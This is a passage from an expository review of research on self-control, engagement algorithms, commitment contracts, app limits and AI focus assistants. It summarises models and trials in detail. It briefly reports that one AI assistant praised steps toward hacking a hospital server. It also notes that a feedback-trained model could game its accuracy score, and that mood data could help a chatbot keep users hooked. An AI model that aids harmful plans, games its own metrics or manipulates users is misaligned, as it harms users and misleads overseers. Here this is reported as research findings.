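In Shirali's model, the user's system 2 decides whether to start each item, and system 1 determines how long she stays with it. The algorithm maximizes engagement time and has two kinds of item: a tempting one, *a*, and one she finds more rewarding, *b*. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention and distract her. Other listeners actually prefer the singer, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds of listener at the start of a session.

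Suppose *a* is worth 0.8 to her and *b* is worth 1, but *a* holds her attention twice as long. If she accepts every offer, the algorithm keeps offering *a*. If she refuses *a*, she gets nothing for that step. But the singer's other fans never refuse, so the algorithm can tell her apart from them and offers her *b* from the next step onwards. She gives up 0.8 once to gain 0.2 on every later step, so she breaks even after four steps at *b*.

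Shirali states the result in terms of an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which she discounts each further step. Refusing pays only if this horizon exceeds

(value of *b*)/(value of *b* − value of *a*) = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps.

He calls the required horizon the burden of alignment. A user with a shorter horizon accepts *a* every time, so in effect the algorithm has trained her. The burden grows as the two items become closer in value. If *a* were worth 0.95, she would need a horizon of 20 steps, although she would also lose less by accepting *a*.

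Her burden also depends on other users. If enough of them share her preference and are known to turn *a* down more than half the time, an engagement-maximizing algorithm will offer *b* from the start, and she won't have to teach it her preference. She needs five steps when fans of the singer dominate the audience.

The example changes if she can also press a button that signals disinterest, which takes 0.05 in effort. Pressing it identifies her, so she no longer has to refuse *a* every time. She still has to refuse it slightly more than half the time, because *a* holds her twice as long as *b* and would otherwise remain the algorithm's better choice even after it identified her. Her first step is now worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.35 instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25. If pressing the button took 0.4 in effort, the advantage would vanish. A low-effort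 signal therefore helps, but someone who doesn't look ahead at all will never press it.

I think real users would find refusing harder than these figures suggest. Shirali's user discounts the future at a constant rate. If that user also had the present bias of β = 0.7 used earlier, and compared refusing now with never refusing, the five-step horizon would rise to about 6.7. A naive user could also plan to start refusing tomorrow. And in this model system 2 can intervene before every item, an opportunity that autoplay removes.

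### A shortcut that does harm unused

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show that having access to an AI system can make a person worse off when resisting the temptation to use it takes effort. In ordinary decision theory, an extra option cannot hurt, because she can ignore it and be no worse off than before.

Their example, in a working paper of August 2026, is a junior researcher choosing between two projects. A successful short project pays 1 now. A successful long project pays more, but only in the next period, and G is the value of that later payment discounted to today. Either project succeeds with probability 0.4 if the researcher works alone and 0.8 if he hands it to an AI system. He also pays a cost of self-control,

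α × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff of what he does)²,

where α measures how hard he finds it to resist. The best immediate payoff available is the expected payoff of the short project, done by whichever method is likeliest to succeed.

Let G = 1.5 and α = 0.8. Without AI, the short project gives the user 0.4 and takes no self-control. The long project has an expected value of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, but it gives him nothing today. Resisting the immediate 0.4 lowers his payoff by 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, to 0.472. This is still more than 0.4, so he chooses the long project.

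When AI becomes available, he could get 0.8 today by letting it do the short project. If he works alone on the long project, he has to resist the full 0.8, which lowers his payoff by 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.512 and leaves 0.088. If he does the short project alone, he still gets 0.4 today, so he has to resist only the difference of 0.4. That lowers his payoff by 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and leaves 0.272.

| Option | Without AI | With AI available |
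|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.272 |
| Long project, alone | 0.472 | 0.088 |
| Short project, done by AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, done by AI | – | 0.688 |

The order of the first two options has reversed, although neither uses AI. Whether he works alone depends on how much he cares about the future. Working alone makes him skilled from the next period on, and a skilled researcher can earn 1 every period, whereas a researcher who lets the AI do the work stays unskilled. Suppose G stays at 1.5 and δ is the weight he puts on everything after the present period. He then does the short project himself if δ is above about 0.725 and hands it to the AI if δ is lower.

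With δ = 0.9, having AI available lowers the average value of his career from 0.947 to 0.927. He still becomes skilled, so he loses only the better project and some peace of mind in the first period. With δ = 0.7, he uses the AI, never learns, and gets 0.80 instead of 0.84. With δ = 0.5, he also uses it and never learns, but by his own standards he is better off, with 0.80 instead of 0.74. In this model, the shortcut therefore harms some users and helps others. It does the most harm to people who are patient enough to care about becoming skilled but not quite patient enough to resist it.

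The reversal depends on the square in the cost formula. If the cost rose in a straight line, at 0.4 for each unit resisted, the long project would lead by 0.44 to 0.40 without AI and by 0.28 to 0.24 with it. The temptation would lower both values by 0.16 and leave their order unchanged. Fudenberg and Levine state that the reversal is impossible in that case. Their other main conclusion, that an unused option can lower welfare, still holds, since he would be 0.16 worse off.

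They also find that AI can encourage people to learn. Suppose G = 4 and α = 3.6, with the same success rates. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 0.4 × 4 − 3.6 × 0.4² = 1.024 from the long project. If he became skilled, the short project would always give him a payoff of 1, and resisting it would reduce his payoff from the long project by 3.6, leaving only 0.4. He would therefore do the short project and get 1. He prefers to stay unskilled because skill would make the short project more tempting.

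Once AI arrives, he faces easy wins anyway. If he carried on unaided, resisting the AI would reduce his payoff to −0.704, while using it would give him at most 0.896. If he is very patient, with δ above about 0.91, his best choice is now to become skilled, which yields 1 per period. He acquires the skill but is worse off than before the AI arrived, when his payoff was 1.024. Judging a technology by how much people learn from it can therefore be misleading.

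The main implication for commitment devices is that a lock can benefit someone who never gives in. In the present-bias model, a person who was sure to go to bed at eleven would have no use for a blocker. On this account, she might be glad of one because it spares her the effort of resisting all evening.

However, the researcher in their model either hands over the whole task or uses no AI at all. They acknowledge that a well-designed AI tutor can help students learn, while unrestricted access can harm exam results. *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood* (Wei and Zhou, 2026) includes this difference in a model of a present-biased child, separating uses that keep the child actively engaged from uses that replace the child's thinking.

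### Why people who need commitment may not buy it

Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. As John describes it in *When Commitment Fails*, the usual theory predicts that sophisticated people will pay for commitment. Yet markets offer few pure commitments, meaning restrictions with no added benefit such as a tax break, and in most experiments only a minority of people accept one when offered.

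Laibson (2015) argues in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that the theory should have predicted this. In his model, a person has one task to do, such as enrolling in a pension plan. The effort costs $20 on average but varies from day to day, because some days are busier than others, and she learns each day's cost only that morning. Each day she delays, she loses $5, roughly what a household on $60,000 a year would forgo by not claiming an employer's pension contributions. Before the first day, she can commit to doing the task that day, whatever it then costs.

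Suppose the effort costs anything from $0 to $40 with equal likelihood, and β = 0.7. With these figures, Laibson's model implies that someone without a commitment acts on the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. Her expected total cost, including delay, is about $16. A person with no present bias would act on the first day when the effort costs less than $20, for an expected total of $15. Procrastination therefore costs her only about a dollar, because much of her delay is a sensible wait for a day when the effort costs less. The commitment would force her to act on a random day, when the effort costs $20 on average, so she is right to refuse it even if she understands herself perfectly.

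Commitment looks better when the effort costs about the same every day. If it always costs between $18 and $22, she gains little by waiting, and her expected total without a commitment is about $23.70. Committing would save her $3.70, but Laibson puts the time and any fee needed to set up a contract at $5, so she doesn't commit.

A partly naive person would see even less reason to bind herself. If her true β is 0.7 but she believes it is 0.85, she expects the commitment to save her about 40 cents. Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is a special case, though he adds that people may accept commitments that are free or nearly free.

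Laibson assumes that only the user knows how busy she is on a given day, so no contract can depend on it. An AI assistant with access to her calendar might have this information too, so it could tailor commitments about chores to her day, much as a blocker that predicts lapses could tailor commitments about bedtimes. It could also bring the set-up cost close to zero.

Employers and schools get around weak demand for discipline by imposing it. Laibson's *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) uses the term "commitment puzzle" for the fact that private institutions use many forcing mechanisms that help people with self-control, yet do not advertise them. App makers can sell a feed more easily than a strict blocker, because a feed already appeals to a naive person, while to sell her a blocker they must first persuade her that she has a self-control problem.

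These models assume that people bind themselves because they expect to give in. *Conquering the inner couch potato* challenges that assumption. In its laboratory tasks, people could choose a larger reward that required effort or waiting, and could remove the easier alternative in advance. Participants hardly ever gave up partway, so they had little weakness of will to guard against, and they bound themselves more often when the larger reward was worth more to them. The paper suggests that removing the alternative made the chosen activity more motivating. If so, willingness to use a blocker is a poor measure of how well people know their own weaknesses. However, a few minutes of effort in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how people behave on their phones at midnight.

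### What the results depend on

Each model assumes an answer to a question that people dispute. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues gives no weight to system 1's enjoyment. At p = 0.7, the user watches 2.3 items that system 2 did not want, and these account for her whole loss. If her impulsive pleasure in each one counted as 1, it would cancel the loss, and raising p could never hurt her. Schelling thought both selves could be authentic, so he would want a reason for giving that pleasure no weight, which cannot be derived from the mathematics.

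The models also assume that users know themselves accurately. The user quits at p = 0.75 because she correctly expects a visit to leave her worse off. If she instead believed that p was 0.5, whatever its true value, she would expect every visit to be worth 1.5 and would keep coming. If the company then raised p to 0.9, she would watch 14 items at a time and lose 6.5 on each visit, and the company would have no reason to stop. The sudden departures that limit the damage in the paper therefore depend on her self-knowledge. Shirali's model likewise assumes that the user knows exactly what each item is worth to her, and it gives the algorithm full information about how every type of user behaves.

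Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit formation, so a visit today has no effect on tomorrow's temptation, and they assume that the mix of content stays the same. This omission of habit could make their conclusions too mild, since a company that lengthened tonight's session would also raise tomorrow's p. Fudenberg and Levine follow a person over time, but they assume that AI is worse than a skilled human at the task. If AI outperformed the experts, their result that skilled people never use it would not hold, and the reward for learning would be smaller.

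Laibson's result comes from a model of a single chore, in which each day's delay does a known, modest amount of harm. Scrolling a feed in the evening is a different problem, because the temptation returns every night and waiting won't bring a quieter day. He leaves open how many realistic situations would make commitment worth a high price.

Algebra cannot establish how common any of these cases is. The values of p, α and β in the examples are illustrative, although β = 0.7 is close to typical estimates. Finding out how a real user fares requires asking her, or offering her a way to bind herself and observing whether she takes it and what she does with the time it frees.

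## Field experiments with commitment contracts and app limits

In 2003, a small bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered some of its customers a savings account that they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid ordinary interest, so the restriction was its only added feature. The economists Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and randomly chosen half to receive the offer. They reported in 2006 that 28% of the people the bank reached had accepted. Women whose answers to questions about money now and money later showed present bias were more likely to accept than other women, as theory predicts for people who are aware of their bias.

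After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who got the offer than in the control group. This average includes customers who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was probably larger. The sums were small, about 400 pesos ($8) per person. Two and a half years after the offer, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

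Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a harsher contract with the same bank and reported the results in 2010. Smokers paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and those who failed lost all of it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it, and they deposited about $11 on average.

Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer didn't affect those who refused it, the whole difference came from the 11% who signed, and signing raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. The researchers gave a surprise test at twelve months and found that the effect had lasted. By then no money had been at stake for six months, so the contract seems to have done more than make smokers abstain for the first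 test. Still, about two-thirds of the signers failed the first test and lost their deposits.

### Signing the wrong contract

A smoker who forfeits $11 and keeps smoking would probably have been better off not signing the contract. John found the same problem among low-income savers in the Philippines, who could open an account with regular instalments and set their own penalty for abandoning the plan. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of the people who opened the account defaulted and paid the penalty. Many seem to have chosen penalties too small to keep them saving, like the woman in the earlier example who believed her β was 0.74 when it was 0.7. Savers who appeared to understand their own present bias were less likely to open the account and less likely to default.

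People may also sign a contract without having a self-control problem that it could fix. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Participants could choose between a sum paid only if they went to the gym often enough and the same sum with no conditions. The contract could never pay more, so the only good reason to choose it was to put pressure on oneself. Many people chose it and exercised more as a result. But about half of them also accepted a contract that paid only if they went to the gym *less* often, though hardly anyone needs both. Carrera and colleagues concluded that part of the demand came from confusion about what the contracts were worth and mistaken beliefs about how well they worked. When they gave some participants information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts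 fell.

To find out whether too much or too little commitment does more harm, researchers have to observe people who wanted a commitment device but did not get one. Ek and Samahita (2022) did this online in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*. Participants spent fifteen minutes copying rows of blurry Greek letters for 50 cents a row, while YouTube videos on topics they chose played in pop-ups and were available below the task. Beforehand, they could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed. A higher offer raised the chance of removal, but never above one half, and 94% of participants worked with the videos present.

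Forty per cent of participants offered to pay something to avoid the videos. Among the people who then faced the videos, 19% had offered more than the distraction cost them in lost earnings, and 48% had offered less. Ek and Samahita found that total losses from undercommitment were nearly five times those from overcommitment. The design may account for part of that gap, because nobody could overpay by more than $1, while someone who missed several rows could lose more. The calculation also leaves out the strain of ignoring the videos. Under Fudenberg and Levine's model, a person might sensibly pay to avoid this strain even if she never clicked, so some of the apparent overpayment could have been worthwhile.

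### Limits on six apps

A 2020 experiment tested more closely the kind of limit that the woman set at breakfast. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 of the average participant's 333 minutes a day on the phone. They restated the findings and gave their current view of the policy questions in a June 2026 brief, also titled *Digital addiction*.

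A randomly chosen 60% of participants received a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could escape it by editing it at the last minute. Phone Dashboard warned participants five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app.

Using the feature was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants who had it set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the trial. Over twelve weeks, participants with the feature used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than those without it. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, and one in five would have given up more than $10.

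The confusion that Carrera and colleagues found does not easily explain these figures. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept choosing limits for twelve weeks, whereas the gym-goers made one choice about an unfamiliar contract. The people who set tighter limits were also those who had said they wanted to use their phones less.

For three weeks, the researchers paid a separate random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes (about 8%) lower in the three weeks after that, which is a sign of habit formation.

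Participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who took her habits into account would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants reduced their use by at most 5 minutes a day in those three weeks before the payments began, although their forecasts showed that they understood the habit and expected the payments to have a lasting effect.

| | App limits | Payment for cutting back |
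|---|---|---|
| Six apps, minutes a day | −22 over twelve weeks | −56 during the three paid weeks |
| Late in the trial | −19 in the last week, limits still on | −12, four to six weeks after the last payment |
| Other apps on the phone | +12 | no detectable change |
| The six apps on other devices, by participants' own estimate | +4 | −8 |

The limits moved 12 minutes of screen time a day to other apps and perhaps 4 to other devices, so the net saving may have been only about 6 minutes a day. The limits may still have worked, because a woman who replaces a feed with an e-book may have got what she wanted. Allcott and colleagues leave open why the payments did not shift time in the same way.

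### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of participants' use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. They calculated this figure by combining the two treatments in a model. No group in the trial cut its use by 48 minutes through limits.

Paying participants $2.50 for each hour they cut reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, so if demand is linear, a reduction of a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a payment of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have. If the limits removed temptation completely, as the model assumes, the average participant values an hour on these apps $1.09 more in the moment than when planning ahead.

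Habit then enlarges the effect. The rate at which the payment effect faded implies that each minute of lasting reduction weakens the habit enough to remove a further 0.49 minutes. That reduction weakens the habit again, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes.

About half of the estimate is therefore measured, and the rest is a projection of what habit would add in the long run. The data give some reason to doubt the projection. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

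Other choices in the model probably make the estimate too low. The true share is higher if the limits left some temptation in place, and the estimate also rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American adult population. The model leaves out any effect of one person's use on her friends' use.

The control group's forecasts suggest mild naivety. These participants underestimated their app use in the coming weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though they had just seen their past use in the survey. In the model, this means they recognized about three-quarters of their own temptation.

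The estimated loss from overuse is modest. By her own earlier standard, a participant lost $1.09 an hour on the least valuable minutes of overuse and almost nothing on the most valuable, so 24.3 minutes of overuse a day cost her about 22 cents, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 participants would pay for the limits. It is also less than the $5 Laibson allowed for the bother of setting up a contract, which may help explain why only 5% of participants were using a limiting app before the trial.

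Allcott and colleagues estimate the total at roughly $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users. They add that overuse does not make social media harmful on balance, since estimates of individual platforms' value to their American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

### Small gains, unevenly spread

Both treatments reduced the behaviour that participants associated with addiction, such as losing sleep over the phone or using it for longer than they intended. The effects on well-being were much smaller. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which Allcott and colleagues put at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. The limits raised it by 0.04, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction.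 Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The average of 48 minutes also describes few people well. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Improvement on the combined survey measures was two to three times larger among participants who had scored high on addiction or had most wanted limits. Because people differ this much, a tool they can adjust or ignore suits them better than one limit for everybody.

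The trial took place early in the pandemic, when most participants had more free time and used their phones more. Their survey answers about 2019 and 2020 suggest that the pandemic did not greatly change their self-control problems. A bigger problem is that short videos have since spread across most platforms, so the six apps as they were in 2020 are a poor proxy for the woman's video app. The participants were also all adults, with an average age of 34.

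### How long to make someone wait

A limit that nobody can lift stops a user from watching another ninety minutes of videos, but it also blocks messages from a friend in trouble. A limit that the user can lift with one tap, as on most phones, does no harm but little good. Allcott and colleagues varied how easily users could extend limits in their trial, randomly dividing the participants with limits into five equal groups. One group could extend a limit immediately, three had to wait two, five and twenty minutes respectively, and the last could not extend it at all.

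The delay is meant to counter present bias. In the earlier arithmetic, an evening of videos was worth 0.4 to the woman at 10:40 but −1.4 when she considered it in advance. If the wait is long enough for the videos to feel like a future reward, she again values them at −1.4 and leaves the app closed. If a message from her friend raised the value of opening the app from 6 to 12, extending her limit would be worth 0.7 × (12 − 8) = 2.8, and she would sit out the wait. The delay lets her choose differently on the two evenings, so the software doesn't have to distinguish between them.

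This all depends on how fast temptation fades. If it lasts an hour, a two-minute wait is only a nuisance. Comparing the five groups could settle this. As of June 2026, the researchers were still preparing a paper on that comparison, *Flexibility through Delay*, with the economists Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, and the brief gave no results for the separate groups.

The 22-minute reduction is therefore an average across soft limits, hard limits and those in between. Use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day if participants had kept strictly to their limits. It fell by less mainly because they extended the limits. About 4% of participants switched them off permanently.

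### Friction apps and the drift to easier settings

Some apps add a delay before another app opens. When a user opens Instagram or TikTok, one sec makes her take a deep breath and wait briefly, then offers to close the app. According to My Teens World, a website for parents, a six-week field study of 280 users published in *PNAS* found that users backed out of about 36% of openings after the pause. By the end, they were trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. If they were still backing out at the same rate, the openings that went through had fallen to about 40% of the first week's attempts (0.63 × 0.64).

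That is a large drop, but it is measured against users' own first week, and people may install such an app when their use is at its worst and about to fall anyway. The more useful finding is that the offer to close the app mattered most, and the wait helped too. This suggests that some of what looks like craving is automatic tapping, and that people will close an app they opened this way if asked.

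Most designers have to decide how strict to make their tools, a problem that Allcott and colleagues also built into their trial. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), a study of a YouTube app with a focus mode that users can turn on and off, reviews earlier tools and finds that stricter ones generally cut screen time more but also frustrate people into abandoning them. Users of HabitLab, a research tool that let them choose among interventions of varying difficulty, tended to start with difficult settings and gradually move to easier ones, but they kept hoping to return to the difficult ones.

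The drift by itself could be sensible. A person might start with a rule too strict to live with and then relax it, which fits Fennell's warning about overcorrection. Repeatedly expecting to return to the strict rule looks more like naivety. Participants in the Phone Dashboard trial drifted less, perhaps because changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so they made them before they were tempted.

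A limit can even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter technosapiens, describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit for a five-minute task often spent more time on the tempting activity than people without one. But people randomly assigned to choose a very low limit, between 10 and 40 seconds, spent less time on it than those with no limit. People may treat a generous limit as an allowance they are free to use up. The task lasted only five minutes, though, and the Phone Dashboard limits reduced use over twelve weeks.

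### A timetable that opens the door

Commitment tools can also make people start something. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (V, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian online web development course that began to require bookings five weeks after it opened. Learners could enter only during a two-hour window they had reserved, but could then stay as long as they liked. Anyone who used a full window earned an extra booking for the same day.

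Learners showed up for 86.8% of 1,862 bookings, where showing up meant watching for more than one minute. They were active for at least half of the booked window in only 54.9% of cases. Among 180 learners who had been studying before the change and then adopted booking, average study days rose from 1.01 to 1.33 a week.

V and colleagues contrast this with an earlier trial in which Baker, Evans and Dee randomly invited some of 18,043 online learners to schedule their study time, without enforcing the schedule, and found no improvement in persistence. V and colleagues credit the difference to enforcement. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the third of active learners who booked had chosen to do so. Across all 810 learners whom the researchers could also follow in a previous course, the change was close to zero, mainly because most had finished before the bookings began.

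The scheme may also be only partly a commitment device. The platform imposed the lock, and learners chose only the hour. The platform had its own reason for wanting bookings, which it used to estimate how much computing capacity it would need. Learners made 87.5% of their bookings on the day itself, which left little time to change their minds. They kept 88.8% of these, compared with 73.6% of bookings made a day ahead and 62.5% of those made two days ahead (only 16 bookings). A same-day promise may be easier to keep because the person already knows what the day looks like, which was Strotz's point about uncertainty.

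### The unwilling, the long run and the plan itself

Trials that people choose to join provide little evidence about those who would never take part. Allcott and colleagues' advertisements reached 3.3 million people, of whom 26,101 clicked and 1,933 ended up in the analysis. Not all of those who stayed were looking for help with their phones, and the 22-minute average includes the 11% who never set an effective limit. But the surveys guided participants to choose limits that matched their own stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that a limit feature offered without this guidance would have done less, so requiring the feature on every phone might not achieve the same effect.

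According to Ek and Samahita, Marotta and Acquisti required some participants to use an app that blocked social media and made the same app optional for others. Productivity and earnings rose significantly in the first group. In the second, only a minority used the app, and the researchers found no effect. Some people who would not have chosen a block evidently earned more with one. Higher earnings don't establish that they were better off, since earnings leave out whatever they enjoyed or learned on the blocked sites.

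Trials on scattered individuals also don't show what would happen if a whole circle of friends cut back together. Each of them might find the feed less interesting and need less willpower to use it less, or might lose touch with people they cared about.

The long-term effects of limits on phone use are mostly unknown. The limits in the 2020 trial ran for twelve weeks, and participants answered their last survey about well-being after six. After a year they might have had more peace of mind, or regretted the lost contact with friends and family. The Philippine trials followed people for longer. The effect on smoking was still present at twelve months, but the effect on savings was gone within three years.

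In nearly every result here, success also means keeping to a plan. The booking study measured how regularly people studied, not what they learned. When a participant extended her limit, Phone Dashboard recorded the extra minutes but not whether she was giving in or answering a friend. Her limit may have been too strict, or she may have set it out of guilt rather than because of anything she valued.

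Asking people again after they have lived with a commitment is a partial check, and the 2020 trial did this in two ways. Participants with limits became more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. The researchers also asked participants what the limits were worth three weeks after they had started using them, in a survey rather than in the middle of a lapse, and 58% would give up money to keep them.

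## Trials of AI assistants as coaches and monitors

Phone Dashboard counted minutes, so it treated time spent watching clips the same as time spent reading a message from a friend in trouble. A language model can read the screen, ask a user what she means by "less video", pick a moment when she is likely to listen, and reply when she objects. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, mostly on young adults and for a few weeks at a time.

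### One session with the Intent Assistant

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built a desktop program called the Intent Assistant. They first interviewed 11 heavy computer users, eight of whom had tried productivity tools. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied, mainly because the tools applied one rule to every situation. One participant had to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube and then got distracted there.

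A session with the Intent Assistant works like this:

1. The user types an intention, such as "study". A language model asks what subject she means and, once she has answered, what materials she will use. She might end up with "watch YouTube lectures on interface design". She can skip the questions.
2. Every two seconds, the program sends the model a screenshot, the name of the application in use and any web address. The model gives the screen a distraction score from 0 (it fits the intention) to 1 (it has nothing to do with it). A score of 0.5 or more counts as off-task.
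3. If she stays off-task for four seconds, a pop-up names what she is doing and politely asks whether she wants to go back to her lectures. It soon disappears by itself, but a new one comes every 30 seconds until she returns. When she does, the program praises her.
4. She can mark a pop-up as mistaken and add a reason. The model then writes a short correction, for example to score YouTube search pages for lectures lower, and the program applies it for up to a day.
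5. She presses a stop button whenever she likes.

The program never locks anything, so this is a soft commitment. It improves on a list of banned sites because it can treat the same video as work for one person and distraction for another. It also doesn't assume that people should always be working. If the user types that she wants to rest and watch YouTube, it treats her office messages as the distraction.

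However, the assistant serves whatever intention the user types, which may not reflect her considered values. When Choi and colleagues entered a plan to hack into a hospital's server as their intention, the assistant praised steps towards it and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction.

### The three-week trial

Choi and colleagues gave 22 students and job-seekers three programs for a week each, in random order. The participants were aged 19 to 39, used a MacBook and reported at least moderate trouble with distraction. One program only recorded the screen. Another had users state an intention at the start of each session and repeated it every 25 minutes. The third program was the Intent Assistant.

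Participants spent an estimated 10.4% of their time off-task with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminders, or about five minutes instead of seven and a half in an average 46-minute session. They rated how well their activity had matched their intention at 4.44 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.23 with the reminders.

Participants rated their concentration at the end of each week. The averages were 2.90 with recording alone, 3.34 with reminders and 3.74 with the assistant. About half of the improvement over recording alone therefore came with the reminder program, which did little more than ask people what they meant to do. The further gain from the assistant was barely statistically significant, and its confidence interval included zero. Participants also found the assistant more disruptive than either of the other programs.

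The main outcome needs careful interpretation because the language model that triggered the pop-ups also estimated how long people were off-task. Choi and colleagues had tested the model on recordings that mixed screens from two unrelated tasks. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of on-task moments when it had only the user's first, vague intention, and about 3% after the clarifying questions. The reminder program asked no such questions, so a person who was actually off-task for 10% of the time in both weeks would have scored about 0.114 with reminders and 0.103 with the assistant. That would account for about a sixth of the reported difference.

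Screenshots also can't show whether someone is daydreaming in front of the right document, and a person might leave that document open just to stop the pop-ups. Participants' ratings offer a partial check, but they correlated only weakly with the model's estimates (−0.2). Participants had heard beforehand that one of the programs contained an AI assistant, and some may have guessed that the researchers hoped it would win. With 22 people and one week per program, the trial is best read as evidence that the approach can work for distracted students in the short run.

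The program also intrudes on privacy in a way that a timer doesn't. It has to see everything on the screen to tell a lecture from a clip, and it sent the images to an outside company's servers to be scored. The researchers masked sensitive details in the images they stored and discarded the originals, but about half of the participants still raised privacy concerns. One turned the program off when making payments. Another was uneasy when it told them not to get distracted during a private chat with someone who had not agreed to be monitored.

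A log of when someone loses focus would also be valuable to a company that wanted to hold that person's attention. Choi and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own computer, which would remove much of this risk.

### When to interrupt and what to say

The Intent Assistant interrupts whenever the screen stops matching the plan. On a phone, people often have no stated plan, so the software has to work out for itself when they are overusing an app. Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Time2Stop*, collected data on participants' phone use, location, movement and surroundings for two weeks, while the participants labelled moments of overuse. A model then learned to predict those moments. During the four weeks of interruptions, participants had a different version of the tool each day:

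- pop-ups at random times
- pop-ups timed by a model that never changed
- pop-ups timed by a model that the researchers retrained every night on the user's feedback
- the same retrained model, with a short explanation of why it had interrupted.

*MindShift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) focused on the content of the messages. When a participant opened an app she had blacklisted, she reported whether she was there out of habit, for a task or to relax. If she chose habit, she also reported whether she was stressed or bored. GPT-3.5 then used her answers, her goals and her recent use to write a message that might comfort her, remind her of a goal or suggest another activity. If she stayed in the app, she got a new message every two minutes, up to a limit.

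| | Orzikulova and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 71, aged 18 to 27 | 25, average age 22 |
| Duration | Eight weeks, four of them with interruptions | Five weeks |
| Main comparison | Pop-ups at random times | A prompt asking why the user had opened the app |
| Leaving the app when interrupted | 29% more often with the retrained model | 45.1% of habitual visits, against 12.7% |
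| Time in the chosen apps | 7–10% below the week before, not statistically significant | 9.8% below the first week |

Better timing clearly made people more willing to leave an app when interrupted, but it had much less effect on their total daily use. In the week before the interruptions began, Orzikulova's participants spent 214 minutes a day in the monitored apps. That fell by about 14 minutes on days with random pop-ups and by about 22 minutes on the best AI days, but the differences among these three totals were not statistically significant. Visits to the apps fell by 7.0% to 8.9% on days with the retrained model, though only for the version without explanations was the drop clearly significant. No group went without pop-ups during the four weeks of interruptions, so part of any fall could have had another cause.

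When interruptions came with an explanation, people agreed with them more often and seemed somewhat more likely to leave the app. Yet they spent slightly more time in their apps on those days than on days when the same model interrupted them without explanation. That difference may be due to chance. Orzikulova and colleagues suspect that some participants left the app without thinking when they saw an explanation, and then came back.

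Orzikulova and colleagues counted an interruption as accurate if the user said it was. A model that learns from such answers every night can improve its score by interrupting users when they are ready to admit overuse and leaving them alone when they would deny it. Watson's doubt about the woman's answer at 10:40 applies to this feedback too. The researchers recognize that compulsive users may give wrong feedback, and suggest that health experts help define overuse.

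In the MindShift trial, the comparison of 45.1% for MindShift with 12.7% for the simple prompt overstates the AI's advantage. The simple prompt always came in the first week, and it gave users one chance to quit, while MindShift could give them several. MindShift's figure is still 38.7% when only its first message is counted. But the simple prompt contained no argument for quitting, so a fixed persuasive sentence might have closed some of the remaining gap.

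A simplified version, which also used GPT-3.5 but ignored the user's state of mind, provides a fairer comparison. Participants used each version for two weeks, in varying order. They quit after 20.1% of the tailored messages and 12.0% of the simpler ones. Information about whether someone is bored or stressed seems to help a model persuade them, and a companion chatbot designed to keep users talking could use the same information.

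### Coaching over several weeks

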